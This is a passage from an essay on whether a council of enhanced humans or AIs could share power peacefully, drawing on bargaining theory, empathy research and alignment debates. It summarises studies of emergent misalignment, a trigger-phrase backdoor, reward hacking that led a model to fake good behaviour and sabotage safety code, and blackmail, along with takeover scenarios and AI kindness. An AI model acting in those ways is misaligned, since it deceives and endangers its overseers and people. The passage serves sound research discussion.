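The steel example from earlier shows why it helps to be able to predict a rival. Ana and Bo each have an even chance of winning all 100 units in a war, and the fighting itself would be as bad for Ana as losing 20 units. Suppose she makes one offer, and Bo either accepts it or goes to war. She knows from her own case roughly how much he fears death and the loss of his cities, so she can tell that fighting would be as bad for him as losing between 15 and 25 units. She offers him 35, the most he could expect from fighting, and he accepts.

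Now suppose that Ana faces Factor. She knows only that war would cost it between 0 and 40 units, and every figure in that range seems equally likely to her. If she offers 50, Factor will certainly accept and she will keep 50. If she offers 40, she has a 75 percent chance of keeping 60 and a 25 percent chance of war, from which she expects 30, for an average of 52.5. She therefore does better by risking war. The average cost of war to her opponent is 20 units in both cases, and the only difference is that she is now less certain of the actual cost.

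Shared psychology reduces this uncertainty most when the members fear the same things. If Chen expects a reward in heaven for dying in defence of a shrine, Ana may badly underestimate how willing he is to fight, and may even conclude that he is bluffing because she would be in his place.

A shared evolved psychology probably gives council members only limited help in detecting each other's lies. Yudkowsky (2006) claims that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise with the same facial expressions. Psychologists dispute how uniform these expressions are, and in experiments people usually do only slightly better than chance at distinguishing lies from truth. Enhancement might make council members better at reading faces, but it might also help them control their own.

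Similar minds can also settle on the same compromise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These are focal points, outcomes that stand out to each side and that each expects to stand out to the other. Ana and Bo both prefer any division between 30 and 70 units to war, but they could fight over which one to choose. An even split gives them an obvious place to stop. If Bo demands 53 instead, Ana has no particular reason to believe he won't demand 56 next. The coastlines that Goldstein mentions as limits on escalation work the same way.

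Some focal points should transfer to AIs, since any agent that can divide can find the halfway point. But Lattice measures the world in tonnes and Factor in computing power, so a border that gives each half the matter might give one nine tenths of the chips. They would then have two obvious ways to divide the world equally and could argue over which to use, whereas two AIs that used the same measure would have only one.

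### Inherited reasons to fight

Evolution also gave people motives that make bargains harder to reach. In a common experiment, one person proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject small offers even though they lose money by doing so. Suppose Ana thinks her past victories entitle her to 55 of the 100 units and would rather fight than be humiliated by taking less, and Bo feels the same way. If they considered only material losses, they would have a bargaining range 40 units wide, but no split can give each of them 55.

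Evolved suspicion may also respond to the wrong evidence. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a man who is less attractive than his wife and becomes jealous even though she is faithful and keeps reassuring him. If unequal attractiveness predicted infidelity among our ancestors better than reassurances did, jealousy could have evolved to respond to the inequality and ignore the reassurances. Distrust of political rivals might work the same way. Chen could have good evidence that Ana and Bo are keeping their treaty and still find it unbearable that they dine together without him.

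Group loyalty, which Fabiano links to hostility toward other groups, can turn such a grievance into a larger war. If Ana insults Chen, his followers may also feel insulted, and a concession that would satisfy him may not satisfy them.

Lattice has no pride to offend, and it would accept a settlement of 31 units from Factor if it expected 30 from war. It would forget an old attack as soon as remembering it stopped being useful. In these respects, Lattice could be easier to coexist with than Ana.

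Losing the desire for revenge can also remove a reason for peace. Suppose Bo could destroy nearly all of Ana's forces in a surprise attack. Retaliating would then gain her nothing, so if she only calculated future gains, she would surrender. But if Bo expects her to be furious enough to burn his cities anyway, he has a reason not to attack. Lattice has no fury, so it might have no reason to retaliate after an attack, even if it had good reason beforehand to want a reputation for retaliating. AIs might solve this by binding themselves in advance to retaliate, and humans could try to do the same with automatic weapons.

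### What almost any agent wants

Artificial agents may still share some motives with each other and with us. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AIs with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Such aims are called convergent instrumental goals because they are useful means to many different final goals. Factor has a reason to defend its computers even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't extend its table of factors if someone switches them off.

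This replaces part of what a shared psychology does for the human council. Lattice can predict that Factor will accept energy in trade, value a promise not to attack its machines, and object to any treaty that lets others rewrite its goals. But Ana had trouble with Factor because she didn't know how much it would lose in a war. Omohundro's argument implies that Factor would usually rather keep its resources than lose them, but it doesn't establish how large a risk Factor would take to gain more.

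An instrumental motive also disappears when it stops serving the final goal. Most people would still want to live even if someone else could do their job better, but Factor might let an enemy destroy it if a copy elsewhere would finish the table sooner. It could therefore care very little about a threat to its hardware one year and a great deal the next, depending on its backups. Some goals also create only a limited need for resources. An AI that only wanted to factor one number and then stop would have little reason to want a third of the world.

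These motives make conflict predictable, but they can also cause it. Lattice knows from its own desire for energy that Factor wants energy too, but this gives Lattice no reason to care whether Factor gets any.

### Social drives from competition

A more optimistic argument holds that competition could give AIs motives much closer to ours. Its defenders point out that human kindness, trust and anger at cheats evolved under intense competition. Groups that cooperated beat people who fought alone, but they lasted only if they punished members who exploited the rest. If many AIs of similar strength had to deal with each other repeatedly, the same pressures might favour those that kept promises and avoided cheats. No single type would necessarily take over, because rivals would specialise in exploiting the weaknesses of any type that became common.

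On this account, values such as "never steal" are partly shortcuts. People can't work out every consequence of every theft, so a simple rule serves them better than calculating each time. The argument's defenders admit that this is a weakness, because a sufficiently capable AI could do the calculation and steal whenever it stood to gain. Large differences in power would also weaken the pressure to cooperate, and AIs able to inspect each other perfectly might not need trust.

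Critics add that cooperating as a strategy differs from wanting to cooperate. An AI that is friendly because friendship is useful might drop its friends as easily as someone drops a calendar they have used for five years when a better one comes along, whereas a person who loves a friend wants to help even when there is nothing to gain. Critics also note that cooperation among AIs need not include people. Companies have reputations and honour contracts, but a world of only companies would have no value to us. And evolution might have solved the problem of living in groups in other ways, producing social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

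Another reason this argument fits a council of three badly is that selection works on populations, in which some members leave more copies or successors than others. It can do little to three agents that never die or reproduce. Lattice, Factor and Pulse could have acquired cooperative habits in an earlier contest among millions of AIs. The survivors might make good council members if that contest favored good partners, but if it favored seizing power before anyone could respond, the council would consist of the three AIs that were best at doing so.

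### Minds that understand only their own kind

AIs with similar designs might predict each other better than humans do. When Chen imagines himself in Ana's place, he uses his own mind as a rough model of hers. If Lattice and Factor had the same design but different goals, Lattice could run a copy of itself with Factor's goal and watch what it did. The copy would lack Factor's memories and secret plans, so the prediction could be wrong, but the method could still greatly reduce each AI's uncertainty about the other. It would help much less in predicting Pulse if Pulse had a different design.

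Humans would be outside this group. Factor could learn about Ana only by studying her, although an AI with a large enough record of human behaviour might become very good at it. It might know from her speech that she was bluffing without having felt the fear she was hiding. Ana could study Factor too, but she couldn't use her own reactions as a guide, and she would have far less time to read its records than it had to read hers. Factor could use what it learned to find an offer she would accept, or the lie she was most likely to believe.

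## Empathy and concern for others

If Factor can work out which lie Ana is most likely to believe, it has empathy in one common sense of the word. Psychologists call this cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what someone else feels, and distinguish it from affective empathy, which means sharing the feeling. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* associates the two with separate brain circuits. Neither amounts to concern, which is wanting another's good for its own sake.

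A con artist relies on cognitive empathy and has no concern for the people he cheats. Sharing a feeling comes closer to providing a motive. If a fisherman's hunger distresses Ana, she has a reason to end her own distress. She could do that by feeding him, but also by telling her staff to stop showing her films of the bay. If she is concerned for him, the second solution won't satisfy her, because he stays hungry whether or not she watches. Concern can also exist without shared feeling, since a doctor can stay calm at the bedside and still care a great deal whether the patient recovers.

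Only concern for others restrains a council member who could take the bay without facing consequences. Understanding the fisherman helps Ana whatever she intends, because she can use it to work out both what he needs and which threat would make him leave.

### Whom people feel for

Human concern varies with who is suffering. In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences* (2010), Hein and colleagues scanned football fans' brains while each fan watched a supporter of his own team or of a rival team in pain. The fan could then reduce the other man's pain by enduring some himself. The best predictors of whether he helped a supporter of his own team were how much concern he reported and the activity in his anterior insula, a region that also responds to one's own pain.

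Refusal to help a rival was instead predicted by activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and by a low opinion of the man in pain. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* connects activity there with pleasure at another's misfortune. That reading is plausible but uncertain, because the region responds to many things. If it is right, some fans had to overcome pleasure at a rival's pain, as well as a lack of sympathy, before they would help him.

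Empathy can also weaken across racial lines. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* describes an experiment in which Chinese and white participants watched clips of a needle or a cotton swab touching someone's face. The needle raised activity in two pain-related brain regions when the face belonged to the viewer's own group, but one of those regions showed no increase when it belonged to the other group. *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* reports that the response also weakens when the observer thinks the sufferer has cheated someone, or hears that the sufferer is getting a lot of money for the pain. Either excuse could easily arise in a council. Ana could tell herself that the villagers had turned down a fair offer for their bay, or that she had paid them well for it.

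Fabiano's doubts about oxytocin as a moral enhancer rest on findings like those in *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (De Dreu, Greer and colleagues, 2010). In three double-blind experiments, men took oxytocin or a placebo, then made choices that affected how much money they, their own group and a competing group received. Oxytocin increased trust and cooperation within the group. It also increased defensive aggression toward the competing group, but not unprovoked attacks.

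Later studies differ on how much hostility oxytocin adds. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) reports more favouritism toward one's own group and, to a lesser extent, lower regard for outsiders. A review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, concludes that oxytocin makes people like their own group more and leaves their feelings about other groups unchanged. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019) gave 480 men oxytocin or a placebo before a contest between groups. Those on oxytocin contributed less to attacks but coordinated them better. None of these findings is settled, since attempts to repeat some other well-known oxytocin results have failed.

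The difference between defence and attack would not reassure outsiders much, because the council decides what counts as a threat. Suppose Ana, Bo and Chen have grown fond of one another, and some villagers sabotage one of Bo's power stations. All three could see a harsh response as protecting a friend.

### People much slower than oneself

Ordinary people might also seem very slow to an enhanced human. Genetic enhancement probably wouldn't make Ana think many times faster, but an implant might. If she thought a thousand times faster than the fisherman, a fifteen-minute conversation with him would feel to her like more than ten days.

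Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* recounts a similar case that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by extremely slow aliens whose society practised something like factory farming. Fridman would have the power to kill them all as he escaped. Yudkowsky assumed that a nice person wouldn't do it, and Fridman eventually agreed.

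Animals are a harder test of people's concern for others than imaginary aliens, because sparing animals means giving something up. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Most of those who eat the meat aren't cruel, and many would be upset to see a pig suffer. But their concern for pigs is weaker than their desire to eat bacon, and they seldom have to see the suffering.

The fisherman has some advantages over a pig in getting Ana to care about him, because he can say what he wants and he looks and sounds like her relatives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, thinks people have inborn detectors that respond to human faces, speech, ways of walking and soft touch. These detectors reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria. Flies are a borderline case, where people and cultures differ. Enhanced humans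 would presumably keep the detectors.

But slave owners saw their slaves' faces and heard them speak every day, so the detectors are not enough. They might also fail if Ana's thoughts ran a thousand times faster, because a human voice would sound to her like a slow drone and a face would hardly seem to move.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes traces human kindness to the brain's reward function, the inborn system that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He proposes that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus add social rewards to it. One of these, Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant when a friend feels good and unpleasant when the friend feels bad. He thinks the circuit works in reverse for enemies, making their suffering pleasant. This would fit the fans Hein and colleagues studied, but their experiment didn't test Byrnes's circuit, which remains a hypothesis.

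The other main drive in Byrnes's account is Approval Reward, which he describes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). If Zoe is paying attention to someone and seems pleased, that person feels good, and so comes to want Zoe to like them and what they do. The reward then spreads to situations where the person only imagines what Zoe would think. Byrnes suspects that most people feel it thousands of times a day. Someone saving for a car enjoys being the sort of person who saves, months before getting the car. People can also take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

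An ordinary reward wouldn't have this effect on a machine. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following the rules, which leaves it free to break them when she isn't watching. The human reward system responds to a person's thoughts as well as their visible behaviour, so people can feel ashamed of planning to cheat before they do it.

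Someone who held a third of the world's power might lose their pride in good conduct. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. If fear of being caught keeps him honest, it should stop working once nobody could catch him. But he dislikes the thought of exposure even when the listener wouldn't mind the lie, and he will happily annoy people when he is sure he's right, so he thinks pride matters more than fear in his case. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for thirty years and, in his view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only under certain conditions.

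On the council, Bo and Chen could still shame Ana, because they are the people whose opinions she can't ignore. But if both admired her for clearing the bay, Approval Reward would push her toward doing it.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthless AI

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes asks how a powerful AI could run a company for years or found a new science, which random actions would almost never achieve. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who already know what to do, or it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them. He calls this search consequentialism.

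In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and the system learns whichever actions score highest. It avoids an action the programmer would hate only if that action lowers the score. In an early case, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled the same targets for points and never finished the race. Byrnes expects far more capable systems to exploit their reward functions in the same way. A system rewarded for making someone happy could forcibly drug them, and one penalized for lying would learn to avoid getting caught.

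Human brains also learn from rewards and plan ahead, but evolution gave them social drives. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent for an AI. He thinks imitation can't produce a superintelligence, because it can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out, so whoever builds one will have to rely on search. He says the resulting system will lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so serves its goals, unless someone first discovers how to prevent it. He doesn't object to ruthless search in a system that plays chess or designs chips.

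If this is right, concern does not transfer to Lattice, Factor and Pulse, and intelligence would not give them it. But an AI could use both imitation and search, which the argument treats as alternatives. A person planning a career, for example, searches for ways to reach a goal, mostly within limits learned from other people.

### What an AI might keep from imitating people

Language models are a counterexample. They begin by learning to predict text that people wrote, and they mostly don't behave like sociopaths. Byrnes agrees, and thinks this is because the people they imitate aren't ruthless. He thinks imitation accounts for almost all of their abilities, but he doesn't expect it to account for the abilities of a superintelligence.

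To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans left alone on Earth, with the brains they had in the Stone Age, invented writing, science and industry. For the models to do the same, something in the box would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that errors would pile up if the models kept whatever seemed right. Ideas would have to be kept according to whether they work, which reintroduces consequentialism. Over the centuries, the results of that test would replace more and more of what the models had learned from people. Byrnes doubts that language models could make such progress. He thinks a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate how the person learns in between well enough to apply it to a new subject.

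A commenter replied that people in the box would also have to test ideas by their results, but wouldn't become ruthless, because they have social instincts. If a model has acquired something similar by imitation, those instincts might govern what it learns later. The commenter added that companies rely increasingly on reinforcement learning to train language models, so evidence that the models' abilities come from imitation may soon be out of date. The commenter took the optimists' side for the sake of argument, but still expected builders to make ruthless AIs by accident.

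The growth of reinforcement learning supports both sides, because it makes language models less likely to remain limited by human text and more likely to acquire the faults Byrnes predicts. The remaining disagreement is about whether the considerate habits that models learn from people survive later training for results.

### How easily considerate behaviour changes

Experiments on current models show that further training can change such habits quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers.

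The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class stayed well behaved, even though it had learned to write the same kind of code. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared. This model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found little wrong with it.

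In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI examined the internal activity of models that had changed in this way and reported a pattern, which they associate with a "toxic persona", that strongly affects the behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, so the change was easy both to cause and to reverse.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training Byrnes worries about, can cause the same sort of change. The OpenAI team found this in reasoning models, and researchers at Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests it could cheat on. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research.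 After standard safety training, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers largely prevented the other misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

Byrnes would partly predict this result, since rewarding success did wear away considerate behaviour. But if rewards alone determined the model's motives, telling it that cheating was acceptable should have made little difference. The instruction did have a substantial effect, probably because the model had learned from people how breaking a rule differs from playing a game. The researchers made sure the model knew about the cheats, so the experiment shows that such a change can happen, but not how often it does.

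Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) identifies internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and shows that they influence what the model does. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on a programming task or to blackmail someone. The paper stresses that these results don't show that the model feels anything. They also don't show that it is concerned for others. A pattern for fear could help a model recognise a frightened user or write a frightened character, which takes only cognitive empathy. Evidence of concern would have to show the model acting for someone's good when it expected no reward and thought nobody would find out.

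### Building the drives in

Byrnes tried in 2026 to work out how to give an AI something like human social drives. The AI would need concepts of human emotions in a form that its reward function could locate and read. It would have to use those concepts whenever it noticed or thought about people, and they would have to trigger reward. Programmers could try to leave out spite by making the AI treat everyone as a friend. But Byrnes worries that an AI without any spite might be bad at simulating other people's feelings, and therefore bad at sympathising with them.

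Byrnes expects trouble even if all this works. The AI might care about too few things and treat people as most people treat bacteria, or care about too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy alone could lead it to strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip, because they would feel wonderful. An AI that mainly wanted admiration could alter people's brains so that they adored it. Byrnes hopes that sympathy and the desire for admiration would restrain each other, as he thinks they do in people. Most people wouldn't force a stranger into a machine that supplies endless pleasure, partly because they wouldn't be proud of it. There should be a level of sympathy that works, between too little and too much, but nobody knows what it is.

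Approval also causes a problem during training, because a person reacts to whether the AI seems honest, so seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would therefore rather start from a dislike of confusion, which he believes can grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it. This is his favourite plan, although he says he hates it and expects it to fail. Even an exact copy of human drives might develop differently in an AI, which doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people.

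### Whether an AI might be slightly kind

An AI might end up with a little concern for others even if nobody deliberately builds it in. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this is quite possible, and Nate Soares disagreed. They were discussing an AI that had already seized power and had no need of people. Christiano still thought there was about a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions, but he disputed the claim that such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone just to use their atoms.

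His evidence was that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, care slightly about weaker creatures. He estimated that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to them. A millionth of a $100 trillion world economy is $100 million a year, and people spend far more than that on animal shelters and nature reserves. With humans as the only example, he found it strange to be confident that AIs would have a million times less kindness.

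Yudkowsky explained human kindness with a list of accidents. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of them, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thought the list worked against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If ten separate influences each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some such influences of their own. AIs learn from people who are often kind, and their trainers reward them for at least appearing kind. He accepted one difference. Evolution shaped human motives before we became clever enough to calculate when kindness benefits us, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness reduces the AI's reward by enough for long enough, the training will remove it.

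Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and most of them would go badly for people. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the results. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Another participant expected that an AI with some affection for humans would prefer to make an improved version of them and be kind to that version.

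Christiano answered that most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what is good for an alien to see that it didn't want to die. Byrnes agrees in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that normal people would react this way, but he attributes this to Approval Reward and wouldn't expect it from an AI without that drive. During the exchange, Soares came to give a little more weight to the possibility of an AI that keeps people alive and reshapes them to suit itself.

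### Niceness toward those who want something else

Soares's examples all involve an AI that has its own idea of how people should turn out. Carlsmith separates this from niceness, which he describes as responding directly to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, a nice agent counts that as a reason not to kill them, whatever it thinks of their way of life. Caring about a pattern gives no such protection, because a powerful enough pleasure-maximising utilitarian could make better use of people's atoms than leaving them in human bodies, and so could a paperclip maximiser.

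Bo has this problem, since he would replace the fisherman with two happier people if he could. Chen's duty to shelter strangers applies to the fisherman himself, so the fisherman is safer with Chen, even though Bo's aim is more generous by most standards.

An agent can give weight to what others want without wanting the same things. Carlsmith imagines law-abiding people who spend their own money making paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but they have no more right to stop it than to ban stamp collecting. In the same way, a nice Lattice could turn its own share of the world into crystal and leave the villages alone. Lattice and Ana would still compete for any land that nobody owned yet.

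Carlsmith rejects the extreme version, in which an agent has no aims except to satisfy everyone else's, because such an agent would have to count the wishes of sadists. He also admits that respecting boundaries requires some way to decide what belongs to whom. It isn't obvious whether a wild animal owns its territory, or whether a government may tax rich paperclip makers to help the poor. A council would face such questions constantly, and a member who wanted the bay could take great care to respect property and still conclude that the village had never owned it.

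### How much kindness is enough

Very small amounts of kindness could matter if an AI had enough resources. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. If Lattice captured the Sun's output but gave up a billionth of it for people's sake, it could leave the Earth's sunlight untouched. If it gave up only a trillionth, the Earth would get about one part in 450 of its present light, which is roughly twenty times the energy humanity now uses but far too little to keep the oceans from freezing. Christiano drew a similar line. He thought that at a billionth people wouldn't have to die, while at a trillionth an AI might store their minds instead of keeping them alive.

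A small amount of kindness also has to compete with the AI's other aims. One critic of Christiano pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. A pig would be better off if humans had never taken any interest in it. So an AI whose aims were one-millionth kindness would be safe only if the rest of its aims gave it no strong reason to harm people and it wasn't afraid that they would build a rival.

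Another critic noted that kindness to people would take the largest share of an AI's resources at the start. An AI that had just taken over might control only the Earth, so leaving people 4 percent of the land would mean giving up 4 percent of what it had. After it had spread through the solar system, the same land would be a negligible part of its holdings, but people would have to survive until then. A patient AI that counted its future resources might make the early sacrifice, but one that was in a hurry or expected a fight probably wouldn't.

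Competition could remove any kindness the AIs had, because generous AIs would fall behind their rivals, just as Chen does when he gives to outsiders. If millions of AIs fought over the same energy, few generous ones would remain after enough generations. AIs that could make reliable agreements might avoid this. Lattice could keep sparing the Earth if Factor and Pulse promised not to exploit the small advantage that sparing it gave them. Peace within the council would then help the outsiders, whereas in Thompson's model it could remove the rivalry that had protected them.

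## Common culture, and what AI learns from human text

If Factor promises not to exploit the advantage that Lattice gives up by sparing the Earth, the two have to agree on what counts as exploiting it. People who grew up with the same customs settle many such questions without discussion. Of the features that might keep a human council at peace, a common culture is the most likely to transfer to AIs, since developers already train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing.

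### What a common culture supplies

A common culture gives negotiators shared meanings for the words they use. If Ana, Bo and Chen sign a treaty that forbids "settlement" of the Amazon but understand the word differently, Bo may build a mining camp there and sincerely say that nobody has settled the land.

It also gives them norms, the rules that people expect one another to follow and disapprove of people breaking. Norms cover cases that a treaty omits. If a storm drives Bo's fleet into Ana's harbour, she lets the crews ashore even if their treaty doesn't mention storms.

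Negotiators with a record of past bargains don't have to start afresh each time. If the three quarrel over the seabed, one of them can propose the arrangement that twelve governments made for Antarctica in 1959, which set aside territorial claims and banned military bases. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AIs should use such records deliberately. It starts from the idea that people with different values should do what they would all agree to in a fair negotiation. Holding that negotiation is usually too slow, so an AI could imagine how it would go or apply a rule from earlier negotiations, depending on how much accuracy the case needs.

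One way they suggest to judge an agreement is to multiply together what each party gains compared with having no agreement. In the steel example, Ana and Bo each expect 30 of the 100 units from a war. An even split gives each a gain of 20, for a product of 400. A 60-40 split gives gains of 30 and 10, for a product of only 300. An agent that already knows the rule "split it evenly" gets the better answer here without doing the calculation.

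A council lacks one part of a culture, the courts and police that punish people who break agreements. But Ana may still lose the respect of people she grew up with if she breaks a treaty.

The council may not have a common culture, because Ana, Bo and Chen could come from different continents. Even if it had one, that wouldn't guarantee peace. The two sides in the American Civil War spoke the same language and read the same Bible, and the killers and victims in Rwanda in 1994 mostly shared a language and a religion. A common faith can even cause conflict if it leads two people to want the same holy hill.

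### What people consider fair

Culture also affects what people think they owe each other. Researchers have studied this with the ultimatum game, the money-splitting experiment described earlier, in which both players get nothing if the second refuses the first's offer. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

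For *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues had twelve field researchers run the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players divided a day or two's wages, in most places with an anonymous partner. The average offer ranged from about 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to about 58 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, compared with about 44 percent in industrial societies.

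Refusals varied just as much. The Machiguenga refused only one offer in 21, although more than three quarters of their offers were below 30 percent. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, refused about a quarter of all offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones.

Henrich and colleagues attribute these differences to everyday life. Lamalera men hunt whales in canoes that need a dozen or more people, so they have to share the catch. Machiguenga people seldom work with anyone outside their family. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt and in a lower position, so a very generous offer can be alarming. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people gained from working together and how much they relied on markets. These two rankings accounted for 68 percent of the variation in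 average offers, while a player's sex, age and wealth explained almost nothing.

The 68 percent is only a rough figure, because the study covered so few societies and the rankings depend on the researchers' judgement. The results also suggest a limit to what culture can change. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that the smallest possible offer was not common in any of the societies.

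Differences this large could cause trouble on a council. If Ana offers Chen 60 of the 100 units to secure peace, and Chen comes from a place where large gifts create large debts, he may refuse because he worries about what she will demand later. Ana would have been delighted with 60, so she may conclude that he wants a war.

### Learning morality from text

Millidge thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AIs, and part of his argument is about culture. He argues that people's inborn drives are largely selfish, and that the morals we most want AIs to have come mainly from societies, which needed their members to cooperate. Societies pass these morals on through language, so a system that learns from language can learn them too. He observes that language models already understand present-day morality very well. If he is right, an AI can acquire human values without having a human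 body or childhood.

The ultimatum games partly support him, since people with much the same inborn drives had very different ideas of a fair offer. The longer report by Henrich and colleagues also cites evidence that children start out playing such games selfishly and become fairer until about age 22. They may be learning fairness from others, or their brains may still be maturing. Byrnes would add that a child already wants approval, so it hurts when her aunt frowns at her for grabbing the biggest piece of cake. A language model that reads about the aunt learns only that people disapprove of grabbing.

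AIs trained on human text might have more of a common culture than Ana, Bo and Chen do, because companies use much the same public writing. Most of that writing comes from industrial societies, and at least one early model played the ultimatum game as people in those societies tend to. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) mention an experiment in which an OpenAI model almost always accepted offers of half or more and almost always refused offers of a tenth or less, which the Machiguenga would have found odd.

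Human text also contains a lot besides good morals. Lattice could learn from it how diplomats keep treaties and how generals break them, and the text does not determine which Lattice will do.

### Knowing a norm and holding it

An AI can know a norm, follow it when someone may be watching, or hold it as a final aim. In people, these don't always go together. Henrich and colleagues report that many Hadza hunters look for ways to avoid sharing their meat, and share it only because they fear gossip and exclusion. Aché hunters in Paraguay, who have no such fear, often leave their kill at the edge of camp and say the hunt failed. Others find the meat and share it out carefully. Both groups know hunters should share, but a Hadza hunter might well eat the meat himself if no one could see him.

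Millidge's observation about language models establishes that they know our norms, but not that they will follow them, since a swindler can also explain exactly why swindling is wrong. Most tests of AIs measure how they behave when they have some reason to think someone is checking. But a council would need members who keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them and nobody could find out.

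Training by reward can widen the gap between knowing a norm and holding it. If developers reward Factor for winning contracts, and customers come back to suppliers who keep their promises, the reward will at first support the norm. But if customers can check delivery dates but not quality, Factor would learn to deliver on time and cut corners elsewhere, though it could still write an excellent essay on honesty. Reward could also strengthen the norm if customers eventually discovered the poor quality and training lasted long enough for Factor to lose their business. The emergent misalignment experiments show that even a little more training can undo good habits.

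### Groups of AIs sharing a lake

Researchers have begun to test how language models treat each other when their interests conflict. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, the best-known early test. In one version, five AI agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone caught and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each, but if each agent takes 20, the lake is empty after one month.

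Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in this and two similar settings, five times in each. Most groups failed, many of them in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full twelve months in 53 percent of runs. When the researchers added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit, this fell to 33 percent, although in some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less. Overall, talking reduced overfishing by 21 percent.

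The failures may have come more from poor foresight than from greed. Groups did significantly better when the researchers had each agent consider what would happen if everyone acted as it planned to. People often use this as a moral test, but it also makes an agent work out that taking 20 tons each would empty the lake. More capable models should need less help working that out.

Later work suggests that the groups' success also depends on equality. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model draw on a shared pool worth up to $120, which doubled each round in the same way. When all four had equal power, GPT-5 groups lasted all twelve rounds in each of five runs. Borah then let one agent, the "king", act after the others and take as much of the remainder as it liked. None of the GPT-5 groups with a king lasted all twelve rounds, and their pools collapsed after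 about four rounds on average.

Every agent in these groups was the same model and had learned the same norms from the same text, so the change came from the king's position. The king also left itself worse off. Among equals, the four agents earned $925 in total, or about $231 each. With a king, the four together averaged $185, so even a king that took all of it would have earned less than an agent did among equals. GPT-4o, a less capable model, did better as king. Its groups survived all five runs, and in the run that Borah illustrates, the king took little until the last round.

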